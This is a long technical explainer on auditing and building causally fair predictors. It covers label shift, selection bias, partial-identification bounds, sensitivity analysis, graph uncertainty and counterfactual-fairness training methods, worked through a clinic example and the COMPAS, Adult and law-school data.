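Under label shift, the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs in both groups. This can happen when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes a positive test. Suppose half of the first group and 10% of the second are ill, and in each group the test is positive for 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. A model that uses only the test result has the same true positive rate in both groups, and the same false positive rate. Measures that depend on how common the illness is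 will differ between the groups. For example, 82% of people who test positive in the first group are ill, compared with 33% in the second.

If the model now receives each person's group and flags anyone whose risk is above 50%, it flags everyone who tests positive in the first group and nobody in the second. Its true positive rate is 90% in the first group and zero in the second, even though its risk estimates are exactly right.

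The table gives the controls that make the comparison equal.

| How the groups differ | Model without group membership | Model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs, for any model; score, for an optimal model | Inputs or score, for an optimal model |
| Label shift | Outcome, for any model | Score, for an optimal model |
| Other differences in outcome rates at the same inputs | None of the three | Score, for an optimal model |

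Controlling for the score tests whether people with the same score have the same outcome rate in each group. If the model doesn't use group membership, controlling for its inputs tests whether group membership gives any further information about the outcome.

Neither test shows that a model is good. If the clinic's tool flagged mild patients instead of severe ones, controlling for severity would still give T=0 for outcomes without treatment. A model that gave everyone their group's average risk would pass the test based on scores but be useless for choosing patients. Controlling for inputs is uninformative if the inputs almost reveal the group, because the weighted population then consists mostly of the group itself. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted comparisons alongside ordinary error rates, and note that separating poor fit from differences between groups is still an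 open problem.

### Experiments with simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues simulated each kind of difference between groups, training models on 50,000 people, testing them on another 20,000, and using 10,000 bootstrap samples for each confidence interval. Under label shift, for example, the outcome occurred in 50% of one group and 10% of the other. The results generally matched the theory. Controlling for inputs removed the gaps between groups under covariate shift, or when the inputs nearly revealed the group. Controlling for the outcome removed them only under label shift, and only for models that didn't use group membership as an input.

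They also used California census records from 2013 to 2018 for two prediction tasks: whether each of 950,197 working adults earned more than $50,000, and whether each of 729,432 lower-income people under about 65 had public health insurance. The rates of both outcomes varied widely between groups. In the income data, 50.4% of white workers and 20.0% of Hispanic workers earned more than $50,000. In the insurance data, 50.7% of Black people and 28.6% of Asian people had public coverage.

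Differences in inputs such as education, occupation and working hours explained more of the performance gaps in the income task than in the insurance task, and adding race and ethnicity improved the income predictions only slightly. In the insurance task, differences in inputs generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. An auditor could reasonably treat covariate shift as an approximation for the income task but not for the insurance task.

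A small group can complicate the test. In the income data, the category "Other" had 8,910 people, less than 1% of the total. The shared model's income scores for these people did not match their actual rates. Training a separate model for each group fixed this, but adding group as an input to the shared model did not. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted "Other" poorly because the group had so few members.

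### How selection into the data affects the comparison

The weighted comparison can be wrong if people are missing from the records. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of people without the outcome in each group. They kept 50% of people with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. Among people with the same inputs and a true risk of 50%, the outcome rate in the remaining data is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.40) = 38% in the first group and 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.40) = 24% in the second. A test that controls for inputs would show a difference that doesn't exist in the full population.

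Controlling for the score can instead give false reassurance. A model with access to group membership would learn the rates in the selected data and pass the test on that data. But a score of 38% would correspond to a true risk of 50% in the first group and 67% in the second.

Other kinds of selection do less damage. If selection depends only on inputs or group membership, an optimal model that uses both remains correct in the full population. If it depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong but still mean the same thing in each group. For example, if the data include 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it, a person with a true risk of 50% gets a score of 67%, whatever their group. If selection depends on the outcome together with inputs or group, the same score can mean different risks in different groups. An auditor can't tell which case applies from the selected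 records alone, so they have to learn how people entered the data or work out how much different kinds of selection could change the result.

### When the comparison supports a causal claim

Reweighting only changes how much each existing record counts, so it can show that a gap in error rates disappears when the groups have the same severity mix, but not what would happen if someone changed that mix. In Pfohl and colleagues' graphs, unmeasured common causes link group membership to inputs and outcomes, and group membership is not itself treated as a cause.

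Suppose better early care turned 200 of group 1's 600 severe cases into mild ones, giving the group the same mix as group 0. Reweighting predicts that the tool's true positive rate would fall from 84% to 70%. That prediction is correct if the newly mild patients have the same 20% risk without treatment as other mild patients. If they kept some hidden damage and had a 40% risk, the rate would fall to 64% (280 / 440). Predicting the effect of such a change therefore requires the same kinds of assumptions as the clinic's treatment rates, applied to severity.

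Controlling for the score is even less like an intervention, because editing a patient's score doesn't change their illness. An auditor can learn how a model responds to an input by changing that input directly. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) does this with language models choosing between simulated patients. Such an experiment measures how the model uses the input, whereas the weighted comparison measures how well its predictions match outcomes in groups with different circumstances.

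## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when the data do not determine the rate

Even when records do not determine a rate, they usually rule out some values. Suppose again that the clinic's database has lost its severity column, and an analyst wants to know what the outcome rate would be if the clinic treated 62% of group 1 at random. The correct rate is 0.364, but without the severity column the analyst can only work out a range that must contain it.

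### Worst-case bounds

Out of every 1,000 people in group 1, the clinic treated 420, and 132 of them had a bad outcome. It did not treat the other 580, and 266 of them had a bad outcome.

If the clinic had treated everyone, those 132 bad outcomes would still have happened. Nobody knows how the 580 untreated people would have fared, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.132 to 0.132 + 0.580 = 0.712. If the clinic had treated nobody, the 266 bad outcomes would still have happened and the other 420 people are the unknown, which gives a range from 0.266 to 0.686. The 62% rule mixes the two cases:

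- lowest rate: 0.62 × 0.132 + 0.38 × 0.266 = 0.18
- highest rate: 0.62 × 0.712 + 0.38 × 0.686 = 0.70

Each end of the range is consistent with the records under some causal model, so a better analysis of the same data could not narrow it. The width of the range, 0.52, is the share of people whose treatment under the random draw would differ from what they got (0.62 × 0.58 + 0.38 × 0.42). A rule that changes treatment for fewer people therefore has narrower bounds. If the clinic kept its 420 existing treatments and added 200 people drawn at random from the untreated, it would also treat 62% of the group, but the bad-outcome rate would lie between 0.31 and 0.51.

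Neither range shows whether the new rule would improve on the present rate of 0.398. Worst-case bounds on the average effect of treatment on a yes-or-no outcome are always 1 wide and include zero. Here they run from −0.55 to 0.45.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If treatment never harms anyone, the untreated people who did well would also have done well with treatment, and the treated people who did badly would also have done badly without it. The range for the 62% rule then shrinks by about half, to between 0.23 and 0.51, which still includes 0.398.

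### An exact rate can hide uncertainty about individuals

With the severity column restored, we can again calculate an exact answer for the 62% rule, but the records still don't show how many people have an outcome that depends on treatment.

In the two models used to illustrate principal fairness, treatment helped 30% of severe patients and harmed nobody, or helped 60% and harmed 30%. Those are the extremes, so the share whose outcome depends on treatment is between 30% and 90%. Among mild patients, the bad-outcome rates without and with treatment are 20% and 10%, so the share is between 10% and 30%. For group 1 as a whole:

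- lowest share: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 22%
- highest share: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%

If the outcome rates with and without treatment are p₁ and p₀, the share of people whose outcome depends on treatment lies between |p₀ − p₁| and the smaller of p₀ + p₁ and 2 − p₀ − p₁. A randomized trial that didn't record severity would give only the overall rates of 0.28 and 0.50, so the upper limit would be 78%. Measuring severity lowers that limit to 66%, and measuring other good predictors of the outcome could lower it further.

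This uncertainty matters to a patient who wants to know whether being refused treatment caused their bad outcome, but a health authority choosing between treatment rules can ignore it because that choice depends only on average outcomes.

### Counterfactual fairness as an optimization problem

Counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals, and Plečko and Bareinboim proved that the records don't identify it when there are mediators. Analysts can still bound it by listing the ways a person could respond. If treatment is either given or withheld and there are two groups, each patient must be one of four types, however numerous and complicated the background factors are. The analyst looks for the shares of each type that match the records and make the answer as low or as high as possible.

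The clinic treats 50% of group 1's severe patients. With severity as a covariate and no hidden confounding, it would treat 80% of them if they were in group 0. The table shows the two extremes.

| Type of severe patient | Fewest switches | Most switches |
|---|---|---|
| Treated in either group | 50% | 30% |
| Treated only as a member of group 0 | 30% | 50% |
| Treated only as a member of group 1 | 0% | 20% |
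| Treated in neither group | 20% | 0% |

Half of the severe patients in group 1 go untreated. Between 60% (30 / 50) and 100% (50 / 50) of these untreated patients would have received treatment in group 0, so their bad-outcome rate would have been between 0.40 and 0.52. Their actual rate is 0.70, so the effect of belonging to group 1 is between 0.18 and 0.30. The two earlier models for these patients gave effects of 0.18 and 0.24, and the bounds cover every model that fits the data.

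Repeating the calculation for the other patients gives three different verdicts. In the last column, an effect of up to 0.1 in either direction counts as acceptable.

| Group 1 patients | Actual rate | Rate as group 0 | Effect of being in group 1 | Counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, untreated | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.30 | No |
| Severe, treated | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.52 | −0.12 to 0 | Undecided |
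| Mild, untreated | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes |
| Mild, treated | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.20 | −0.10 to 0 | Yes |

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) sets up this search for any graph of categorical variables. Its criterion, path-specific counterfactual fairness, covers total, direct and indirect effects, for everyone or for people with a given profile. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of response types. Both the observed distribution and the effect are linear in those probabilities, so a linear program can find the smallest and largest possible effects. These bounds are as tight as possible because the probabilities can represent every model that fits the graph.

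The number of response types grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes has 16, and one with four has 65,536. Wu and colleagues note that only the variables responsible for the ambiguity need response types, which makes many problems manageable.

### How wide the bounds are in practice

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) give a simpler method in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*. They assume no hidden common causes and show that the rate for a profile is unidentifiable exactly when the profile includes a mediator on a path to the prediction. Their bounds replace the unknown mediator value with whichever value gives the lowest or highest rate. For the clinic's severe untreated patients, the bounds are 0.40 (everyone treated) and 0.70 (nobody treated), so the effect could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30. The formula is quick to apply,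 but it does not use the fact that at least 60% of these patients would have received treatment in group 0. As a result, its bounds are too wide to show whether the effect is within a tolerance of 0.1, while the tighter bounds are narrow enough to do so.

Wu, Zhang and Wu tested their bounds on 100,000 records simulated from a model they had built, so they knew the true effects. The bounds contained the true effect for all four profiles and were between 0.23 and 0.29 wide. With a tolerance of 0.05, the bounds correctly showed unfairness for three profiles. The fourth profile's true effect of −0.04 was within the tolerance, but its bounds ran from −0.08 to 0.15, which was too wide a range to confirm fairness.

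The comparison in *PC-Fairness* shows how much the tighter method helps and when it doesn't. The three rows are examples from simulated data, and only the third comes from data with a hidden confounder.

| Simulated case | True effect | Earlier bounds | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific effect, everyone | 0.179 | −0.261 to 0.266 | 0.177 to 0.184 |
| Total effect, one profile | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 |
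| Path-specific effect, one profile, hidden confounder | 0.151 | not calculated | −0.455 to 0.545 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the earlier bounds do not determine whether either of the first two cases is fair, while the linear program shows that the first is unfair and the second is fair. With the hidden confounder, the bounds for all four profiles are exactly 1 wide, the maximum, because the counterfactual rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

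Wu and colleagues also bounded the effect of sex on income for eight profiles of age, education and marital status in the Adult dataset. The bounds were 0.04 to 0.27 wide. At the same tolerance, four profiles failed, one passed and three remained undecided. This analysis assumed no hidden confounding, so getting bounds narrow enough to be useful depended on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

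### Sampling the models that fit

The 2025 paper *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* allows for hidden confounders and sampling error. An algorithm first learns which causal graphs fit the data, and the analyst discards any that contradict background knowledge. A second algorithm repeatedly assigns each record to one of a limited number of hidden states, then draws state probabilities consistent with those assignments. For a graph with four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 states are enough to represent any model. Each round produces one value of the effect, and the middle 95% of these values form an interval for the effect.

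In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values. The paper then examined COMPAS risk scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high.

| Protected attribute | Effect on receiving a high score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Race (Black or not) | Spurious | 0.235 to 0.277 |
| Age (over 30 or under) | Direct | −0.235 to 0.001 |
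| Sex (male or female) | Indirect | −0.058 to 0.174 |
| Sex (male or female) | Spurious | −0.128 to 0.152 |

The race result depends mostly on the learned graph, which has no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect must equal the whole observed gap of 0.254. Because the graph already determines how the gap is divided, the interval reflects mainly sampling error. If race affects people's criminal records, for instance through policing, part of that gap should be counted as an indirect effect.

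Wide intervals can still show the direction of an effect. According to the paper, a woman charged with a misdemeanor who has at most two prior offenses would be 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score if she were a man. For a woman charged with a felony who has more than two priors, the same change would make a high score 2 to 41 percentage points less likely. These opposite effects would partly cancel in an average over all women.

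These intervals leave out the most extreme 5% of sampled models, so they are not worst-case bounds. Which models count as extreme depends on how likely the analyst considered each one beforehand. In the clinic without severity, if the analyst treats all values of the two unknown rates as equally likely, the middle 95% for the 62% rule runs from 0.24 to 0.65, compared with worst-case bounds of 0.18 and 0.70. Unlimited data wouldn't change either range. The paper suggests using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

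### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Worst-case bounds allow for confounders of any strength, however implausible. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn a finding, so people who know the clinic can judge whether one that strong is likely to exist.

Take the finding that treating group 1 at group 0's rates for each severity would halve the gap, from 0.124 to 0.062. Suppose that untreated patients have worse prospects than equally severe treated patients for some unrecorded reason. Let δ be the resulting difference in their bad-outcome rates if both had the same treatment. At a given severity, let p be the clinic's current treatment rate and q the new one. Treating everyone would then give a rate (1 − p)δ higher than the records suggest, and treating nobody would give one pδ lower. The new rule combines these in proportions q and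 1 − q, so

error in the estimated rate = q(1 − p)δ − (1 − q)pδ = (q − p)δ.

The error is the hidden difference, δ, times the change in the treatment rate. For severe patients, treatment rises by 30 points and the estimated bad-outcome rate falls by 9 points, so δ would have to be 0.09 / 0.3 = 30 points to eliminate the improvement. For mild patients, δ would have to be 0.02 / 0.2 = 10 points. If δ were half as large at each severity, the gap would be 0.093 instead of 0.062.

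For a single yes-or-no factor, δ is the factor's effect on the outcome times the difference between the shares of untreated and treated patients who have it. If frailty raised the risk of a bad outcome by 40 percentage points, a δ of 30 points would require, for example, that 85% of untreated severe patients but only 10% of treated ones were frail.

Leaving out severity changes the apparent effect of treatment by 7.6 points, from 22 to 14.4. To cancel the finding among severe patients, a hidden factor would have to cause about four times as much distortion, and in the opposite direction. Doctors would have to be treating the patients most likely to do well anyway. If they instead treat the patients who look worst, δ is negative and equal treatment would help more than estimated.

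Confounding in group 0 doesn't affect this calculation because the analyst takes that group's treatment rates and actual outcomes directly from the records.

The error is proportional to q − p, so estimates for small policy changes, such as the one in Jackson and colleagues' blood pressure study, are hard to overturn. However, the estimated effects are also small.

### Errors in the recorded outcomes

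Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, apply the same approach to other problems with the data: the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one, people are missing, or some other policy affected the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates influence who repays. For each assumed size of the problem, such as the share of outcomes recorded wrongly, the analyst calculates worst-case bounds on the fairness measure. The finding is fragile if a small problem is enough to make the bounds uninformative.

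They examined 14 benchmark datasets and judged that all had at least one of these problems and about 60% had all three. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the datasets to satisfy various fairness criteria. Demographic parity was the least sensitive to errors. Criteria that compare outcome rates among people with the same prediction were the most sensitive, with equalized odds in between. For a classifier trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, the gap could reach its largest possible value if 5% of outcomes were recorded wrongly and 5% of people were missing.

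For example, suppose 5% of the clinic's 2,000 recorded outcomes are wrong, and all 100 errors are in group 0. For the tool that flags severe patients, the true positive rate in that group, calculated from the recorded outcomes, is 184 / 274 = 67%. The correct rate could be as low as 84 / 174 = 48% or as high as 100%. The range is this wide because the errors are concentrated among the few people with bad outcomes. The errors don't affect demographic parity, which compares only the shares flagged, 60% and 40%.

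These are worst cases, and a plausible assumption can change them greatly. COMPAS researchers want to know who reoffends, but the data record only who gets caught. Suppose that everyone recorded as reoffending really did, and that among people in the same group who reoffend, the chance of getting caught is unrelated to the prediction. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the recorded false negative rate then equals the true rate, however many offenses go undetected. The second assumption would fail if police watched people with high scores more closely. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time, so that readers can see which ones produce the result.

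### People who are missing from the records

Selection into the data is a separate problem from confounding, and measuring more covariates doesn't necessarily solve it. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that group membership often affects who gets recorded.

The main example is a dataset of American law students. A common causal model lets sex affect college grades and admission test scores but assumes that sex shares no hidden cause with them. The model implies that the men in the data, had they been born female, would on average look like the women in the data. For the whole population, that implication is fairly reasonable, since birth sex is close to random. But some of the men in the data might never have applied to law school if they had been born female, and the women who did apply may have overcome obstacles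 that deterred others.

The clinic's records could hide a problem of this kind. Suppose that 1,500 people in group 1 are ill, 600 severely and 900 mildly. All the severe cases come to the clinic, but only 400 of the mild ones do, because group 1 has trouble getting appointments. Everyone in group 0 who is ill comes. The clinic's table looks exactly as before, but its interpretation changes:

| | Clinic records | Everyone who is ill |
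|---|---|---|
| Severe cases in group 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Severe cases in group 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Bad-outcome rate, group 1 | 0.398 | 0.332 |
| Bad-outcome rate, group 0 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Gap | 0.124 | 0.058 |
| Gap after equal access and treatment | Not applicable | 0 |

The 500 people who stayed away go untreated, and 100 of them have a bad outcome, so the rate is (398 + 100) / 1,500 = 0.332. The groups are equally sick, but an analyst using only the clinic's records would attribute half of the gap to group 1 being sicker. Unequal access and treatment account for the entire gap among people who are ill.

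The estimate of 0.336 under group 0's treatment practice remains correct for the people who come to the clinic, but estimates of the effect of changing group membership can be wrong. According to the records, a mild patient in group 0 has a bad-outcome rate of 0.15 and would have a rate of 0.17 in group 1. But if they had been in group 1, they would have had a five-in-nine chance of not coming to the clinic, in which case their rate would be 0.20. Their overall rate in group 1 would then be (4/9) × 0.17 + (5/9) × 0.20 = 0.187, so the effect of group membership is 0.037 instead of 0.02.

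Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic describe three situations in which the usual model still holds: the data cover everyone, the data are a sample whose selection doesn't depend on the relevant characteristics, or the different influences on selection happen to cancel out. They consider the third hard to defend in fairness research.

They also derive a test of the usual model. Women made up 33% of the Adult dataset but 50.9% of the US population, so women entered the data at (0.33 / 0.509) / (0.67 / 0.491) = 0.475 times the rate of men. If the model were correct, every kind of woman would enter at 0.475 times the rate that would apply if she were a man. The rate for men can't exceed 100%, so no kind of woman could have more than a 47.5% chance of inclusion. But the dataset's creators included everyone in the census database who met fixed conditions, such as having worked some hours and earned more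 than $100. Women who met the conditions had a 100% chance of inclusion, so the model fails the test. Passing would be only weak evidence for the model, because selection can distort a comparison without breaking this limit.

The failure also affects path-specific effects. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic point out that calculating them for Berkeley admissions requires the same kind of model. If sex and ability both influence who applies to graduate school, the men and women who apply may differ in ability even if men and women in general do not.

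Suppose a disability halves the time a student can study, and the student still earns good enough grades to apply to law school. Without the disability, that student would probably have been exceptional. The usual model predicts that they would have looked like the average applicant who has no disability, so a prediction that satisfies counterfactual fairness under that model would undervalue them.

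If the missing people are a known share of the population, an analyst can bound the rate for the whole population. Suppose that changing group membership would change the prediction for 10% of the people in the records, and 5% of the population is missing. The rate for the whole population must lie between 0.95 × 10% = 9.5%, if the prediction would change for none of the missing people, and 9.5% + 5% = 14.5%, if it would change for all of them. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, the bounds on three causal measures widen steadily in this way as more people go missing. In the clinic example, a third of group 1 is missing, so the bounds would be too wide to be very informative.

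### When the causal graph is uncertain

Every method so far starts with a causal graph or learns one. Learning one from data is difficult, partly because ten variables have about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs and different graphs can imply the same statistical pattern. For example, A → B → C and A ← B → C both imply that A and C are unrelated among people with the same B. For the same reason, the clinic's records did not determine the role of severity.

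One response is to audit a model under many causal graphs. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) repeatedly resample the data and run a graph-learning algorithm on each sample. They list every fully directed graph consistent with each result, after excluding arrows that the analyst considers impossible. For each graph, they fit equations, change each person's protected attribute and record how often the prediction changes. The spread of these rates across graphs shows how much the audit's result depends on the choice of graph.

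In a synthetic example with 1,000 records and three variables, the analyst's restrictions mattered a great deal. The table shows how many of a logistic regression's unfavorable predictions would become favorable if the protected attribute changed from 0 to 1.

| Restriction on the graph | Average share switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| Protected attribute comes before the other variables | 57.9% | 50% to 67% |
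| Protected attribute has no direct effect on the first variable | 0.4% | 0% to 7% |

The second and third restrictions lead to confident but opposite conclusions from the same data. A narrow interval therefore shows only that the remaining graphs agree, not that the analyst was right to exclude the others.

Valério and colleagues also trained three classifiers to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data without using race. They assumed that race, age and sex come before all other variables in the causal order and do not affect one another. Under these assumptions, changing white defendants' race to Black would switch between 27% and 42% of their "won't reoffend" predictions to "will reoffend", depending on the classifier. Each 95% interval was less than 5 percentage points wide. In the Adult data, they found little sign of discrimination without any restrictions, though the uncertainty was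 high. They found clear unfairness to women after imposing a similar order.

The COMPAS result is hard to reconcile with *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), whose graph for the same source of data has no causal path from race to the score. The two analyses concern different predictions, but more fundamentally, they differ in their assumptions about hidden causes. The 2025 paper allows hidden causes and attributes the association between race and the score to them. Valério and colleagues rule them out, and so interpret an association between race and prior offenses as an effect of race. Both papers report narrow intervals that do not include the uncertainty about this assumption.

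A second response is to train a model that would be acceptable under any of the plausible graphs. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) consider graphs in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. They penalize the model if intervening on the protected attribute would change the distribution of its predictions while any characteristics that count as fair reasons are held fixed. This lets the model use information it would lose if it were restricted to variables that the protected attribute definitely doesn't affect. The method assumes no hidden confounders and no selection bias.

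*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) groups variables into clusters, such as all medical tests or all measures of education, to make the causal graph easier to learn. Learning arrows between clusters takes far fewer statistical tests than learning them between individual variables. Where the direction of an arrow remains unknown, the method finds the sets of clusters that might be needed to control for confounding. It estimates the unfairness of the model's predictions with each set and adds the largest estimate as a penalty during training. If the learned graph is right, at least one set is correct, so the penalty is at least as large as the estimate from a correct set, even if no one knows which set that is.

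Chikahara tested the method on 20 simulated datasets of 5,000 records for each number of variables. With 45 variables in 15 clusters and linear relationships, average unfairness was 0.020, compared with 0.040 for Zuo and colleagues' method and 0.081 for a model with no fairness constraint. Zero would mean identical distributions of predictions. Prediction errors were about the same for the two fairness methods (0.67) and lower for the unconstrained model (0.55). Unfairness varied between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.036 for the new method, so the method may not be fairer on a particular dataset even though it was fairer on average.

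On real data, the new method was also fairer on average than the other, with unfairness of 0.065 against 0.082 for German credit records and 0.001 against 0.005 for university students. The difference on the Adult data was negligible, at 0.014 against 0.015. Chikahara had to calculate these figures using causal graphs from earlier studies, so they are only as reliable as those graphs.

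## Building a predictor that is fair in the hypothetical population

To meet a causal criterion, a developer can restrict a predictor's inputs, train it on a corrected distribution, or correct each person's record before making a prediction. All three approaches need a causal model, but they differ in how they handle features that the protected attribute has influenced.

### Using only what the protected attribute does not affect

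A prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that group membership does not affect, because changing a person's group would leave all of them as they were. Kusner and colleagues base their training method on this fact and describe three levels of assumption:

- Level 1 uses only recorded features that the protected attribute does not affect. It requires little causal knowledge, but there may be few such features or none.
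- Level 2 assumes that unrecorded background factors, such as a student's knowledge, influence the recorded features. The analyst infers their likely values for each person.
- Level 3 assumes that each feature equals a function of the protected attribute plus an error term. The analyst calculates the error terms and uses them as inputs.

Leaving out the protected attribute can make a prediction less fair. In an example from "Counterfactual Fairness", aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color alone would overcharge them. In a linear model, adding race as an input fixes this, because the model can then isolate the part of the color preference that comes from aggression.

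At Level 2, the analyst fits the causal model and, for each person, draws many values of the background factors consistent with that person's group and features. The analyst then trains a model to predict the outcome from those draws. For a new person, the analyst draws values in the same way and averages the model's predictions over them.

In the clinic example, suppose that severity is a mediator and that patients would keep the same rank in proneness to severe illness if their group changed. The most prone 40% would be severely ill in either group, the next 20% only in group 1, and the rest in neither. Averaging the two groups' outcome rates gives these three kinds of patient predicted risks of 50.5%, 35% and 16%. A severe patient in group 1 has a two-thirds chance of being the first kind and a one-third chance of being the second, so their score is the weighted average of those two risks,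 45.3%.

| Patient | Recorded bad-outcome rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, severe | 55% | 45.3% |
| Group 1, mild | 17% | 16.0% |
| Group 0, severe | 46% | 50.5% |
| Group 0, mild | 15% | 22.3% |

Severe patients in group 1 get a lower score than severe patients in group 0, even though group 1's severe patients have more bad outcomes. The method attributes some of their illness to group membership and removes that part from the score. That might be reasonable if a high score meant a higher insurance premium, but it would be harmful if a high score led to treatment.

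These averaged scores aren't exactly counterfactually fair either. If severe patients from group 1 had been in group 0, they would score 41.1% on average instead of 45.3%. This happens because the analyst knows only the range of each patient's rank, and that range depends on group.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year law grades from earlier grades and the law school admission test. They assumed that race and sex affect both, so neither feature could be used at Level 1.

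For Level 2, they assumed that a single factor, knowledge, is unrelated to race and sex and affects earlier grades, test scores and law grades. For Level 3, they predicted earlier grades and test scores from race and sex, and used the differences between the actual and predicted values as inputs. They trained each model on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest.

| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
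|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, test score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades, test score | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Error terms for earlier grades and test score | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors are only 5% to 6% larger than the full model's, but none of the models predicts grades well. If the grades have a standard deviation of 1, predicting the average grade for everyone would produce an error of 1. The full model would then explain 24% of the variance in grades, compared with 16% for Level 3 and 14% for Level 2.

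Kusner and colleagues also checked whether the full and unaware models were counterfactually fair. They simulated students from the fitted Level 2 model, once with their original race and sex and once with one of these changed. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, but shifted the unaware model's less. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted model had only weak links from sex to grades and test scores. This check assumes the Level 2 causal model is true, so it does not show how real students' grades would have differed.

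### Training on the closest fair distribution

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along causal paths that someone has judged unfair. They look for a distribution P* in which that effect lies within chosen limits and which is otherwise as close as possible to the observed distribution P. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

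Σ_v P(v) × log(P(v) / P*(v)),

where v runs over all combinations of the recorded variables. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. In practice, the analyst chooses the model parameters that make the records most probable, subject to the limit on the unfair effect.

The "fair" distribution closest to the observed one can be one in which treatment does nothing. Suppose that severity is a covariate in the clinic, and the unfair effect at each severity runs from group through treatment to outcome. This effect disappears if the clinic treats both groups at the same rate, which gives a divergence of at least 0.034. It also disappears if treatment has no effect on anyone, and the divergence can then be as low as 0.026, which makes this the closer distribution. To avoid this result, the analyst has to specify which parts of the process may change as well as which effect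 must be removed.

If only treatment decisions may change, the closest fair distribution has 62% of severe cases and 42% of mild ones treated in each group, the same rates as in the clinic's pooled rule. A model trained on this distribution must still make predictions for the clinic's actual patients. An untreated severe patient in group 1 might have been treated under the fair distribution, but their file doesn't show whether they would have been. Using their actual treatment status would carry the clinic's unequal practice into the prediction.

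Nabi and Shpitser's solution is to use only the information that has the same distribution in P and P*, and to average over the rest. For the clinic, this means predicting from severity alone:

- severe: 0.62 × 0.4 + 0.38 × 0.7 = 0.514
- mild: 0.42 × 0.1 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.158

Treated and untreated severe patients now get the same score, though 40% of the treated and 70% of the untreated actually have bad outcomes. An analyst who adjusts fewer parts of the distribution can use more of each new patient's record, but P* will generally be further from P.

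They applied the method to two familiar datasets. In the COMPAS data, they counted only the direct effect of race on reoffending as unfair. In their unconstrained model, changing a white defendant's race to Black would multiply the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping that ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping race from the model instead reduced it to 64.0%.

In the Adult data, the unfair effect of sex on income included both its direct effect and its effect through marital status. Constraining this effect removed much more information, and accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Dropping sex from the model kept accuracy at 82% but did not remove the unfair effect.

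The method also depends on estimating the unfair effect correctly. In one simulation, a model with the wrong equation for the outcome appeared to keep the direct effect between −0.5 and 0.5. A more robust estimator, applied to the same solution, gave a direct effect of 3.07.

Analysts can sometimes avoid averaging over so much information. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, train on old and new cases together and treat the new cases' outcomes as missing data. The fairness constraint then covers the new cases too, so the model can use their full records. In a simulation with 5,000 people, a fifth of whom had no recorded outcome, the mean squared error was 0.999 without a constraint and 3.497 with the original method. The best of the new methods reduced it to 1.166 while still keeping the direct effect close to zero. The main drawback of this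 approach is that the analyst has to retrain the model whenever new cases arrive.

### Moving each person to the same rank in the other group

The rank-preserving method of Bothmann and colleagues corrects the records themselves, including new applicants' records. Suppose a woman asks to borrow €2,600 and men are the reference group.

1. Fit one model of loan size by age for women and another for men. The women's model predicts €2,000 at her age, so her request is €600 above the prediction.
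2. Find her rank among women. Her excess is larger than that of 80% of them.
3. Find the same rank among men. The 80th percentile of men's excesses is €900.
4. Add this to the men's prediction for her age. If that is €3,000, her corrected request is €3,900.

The analyst corrects every other feature that sex affects in the same way, and then corrects the outcomes in the training data. The analyst trains an ordinary model on the corrected data, without sex as an input, and uses it to make the predictions. A new female applicant's features must be corrected in the same way before the model is applied, while men's features stay as they are.

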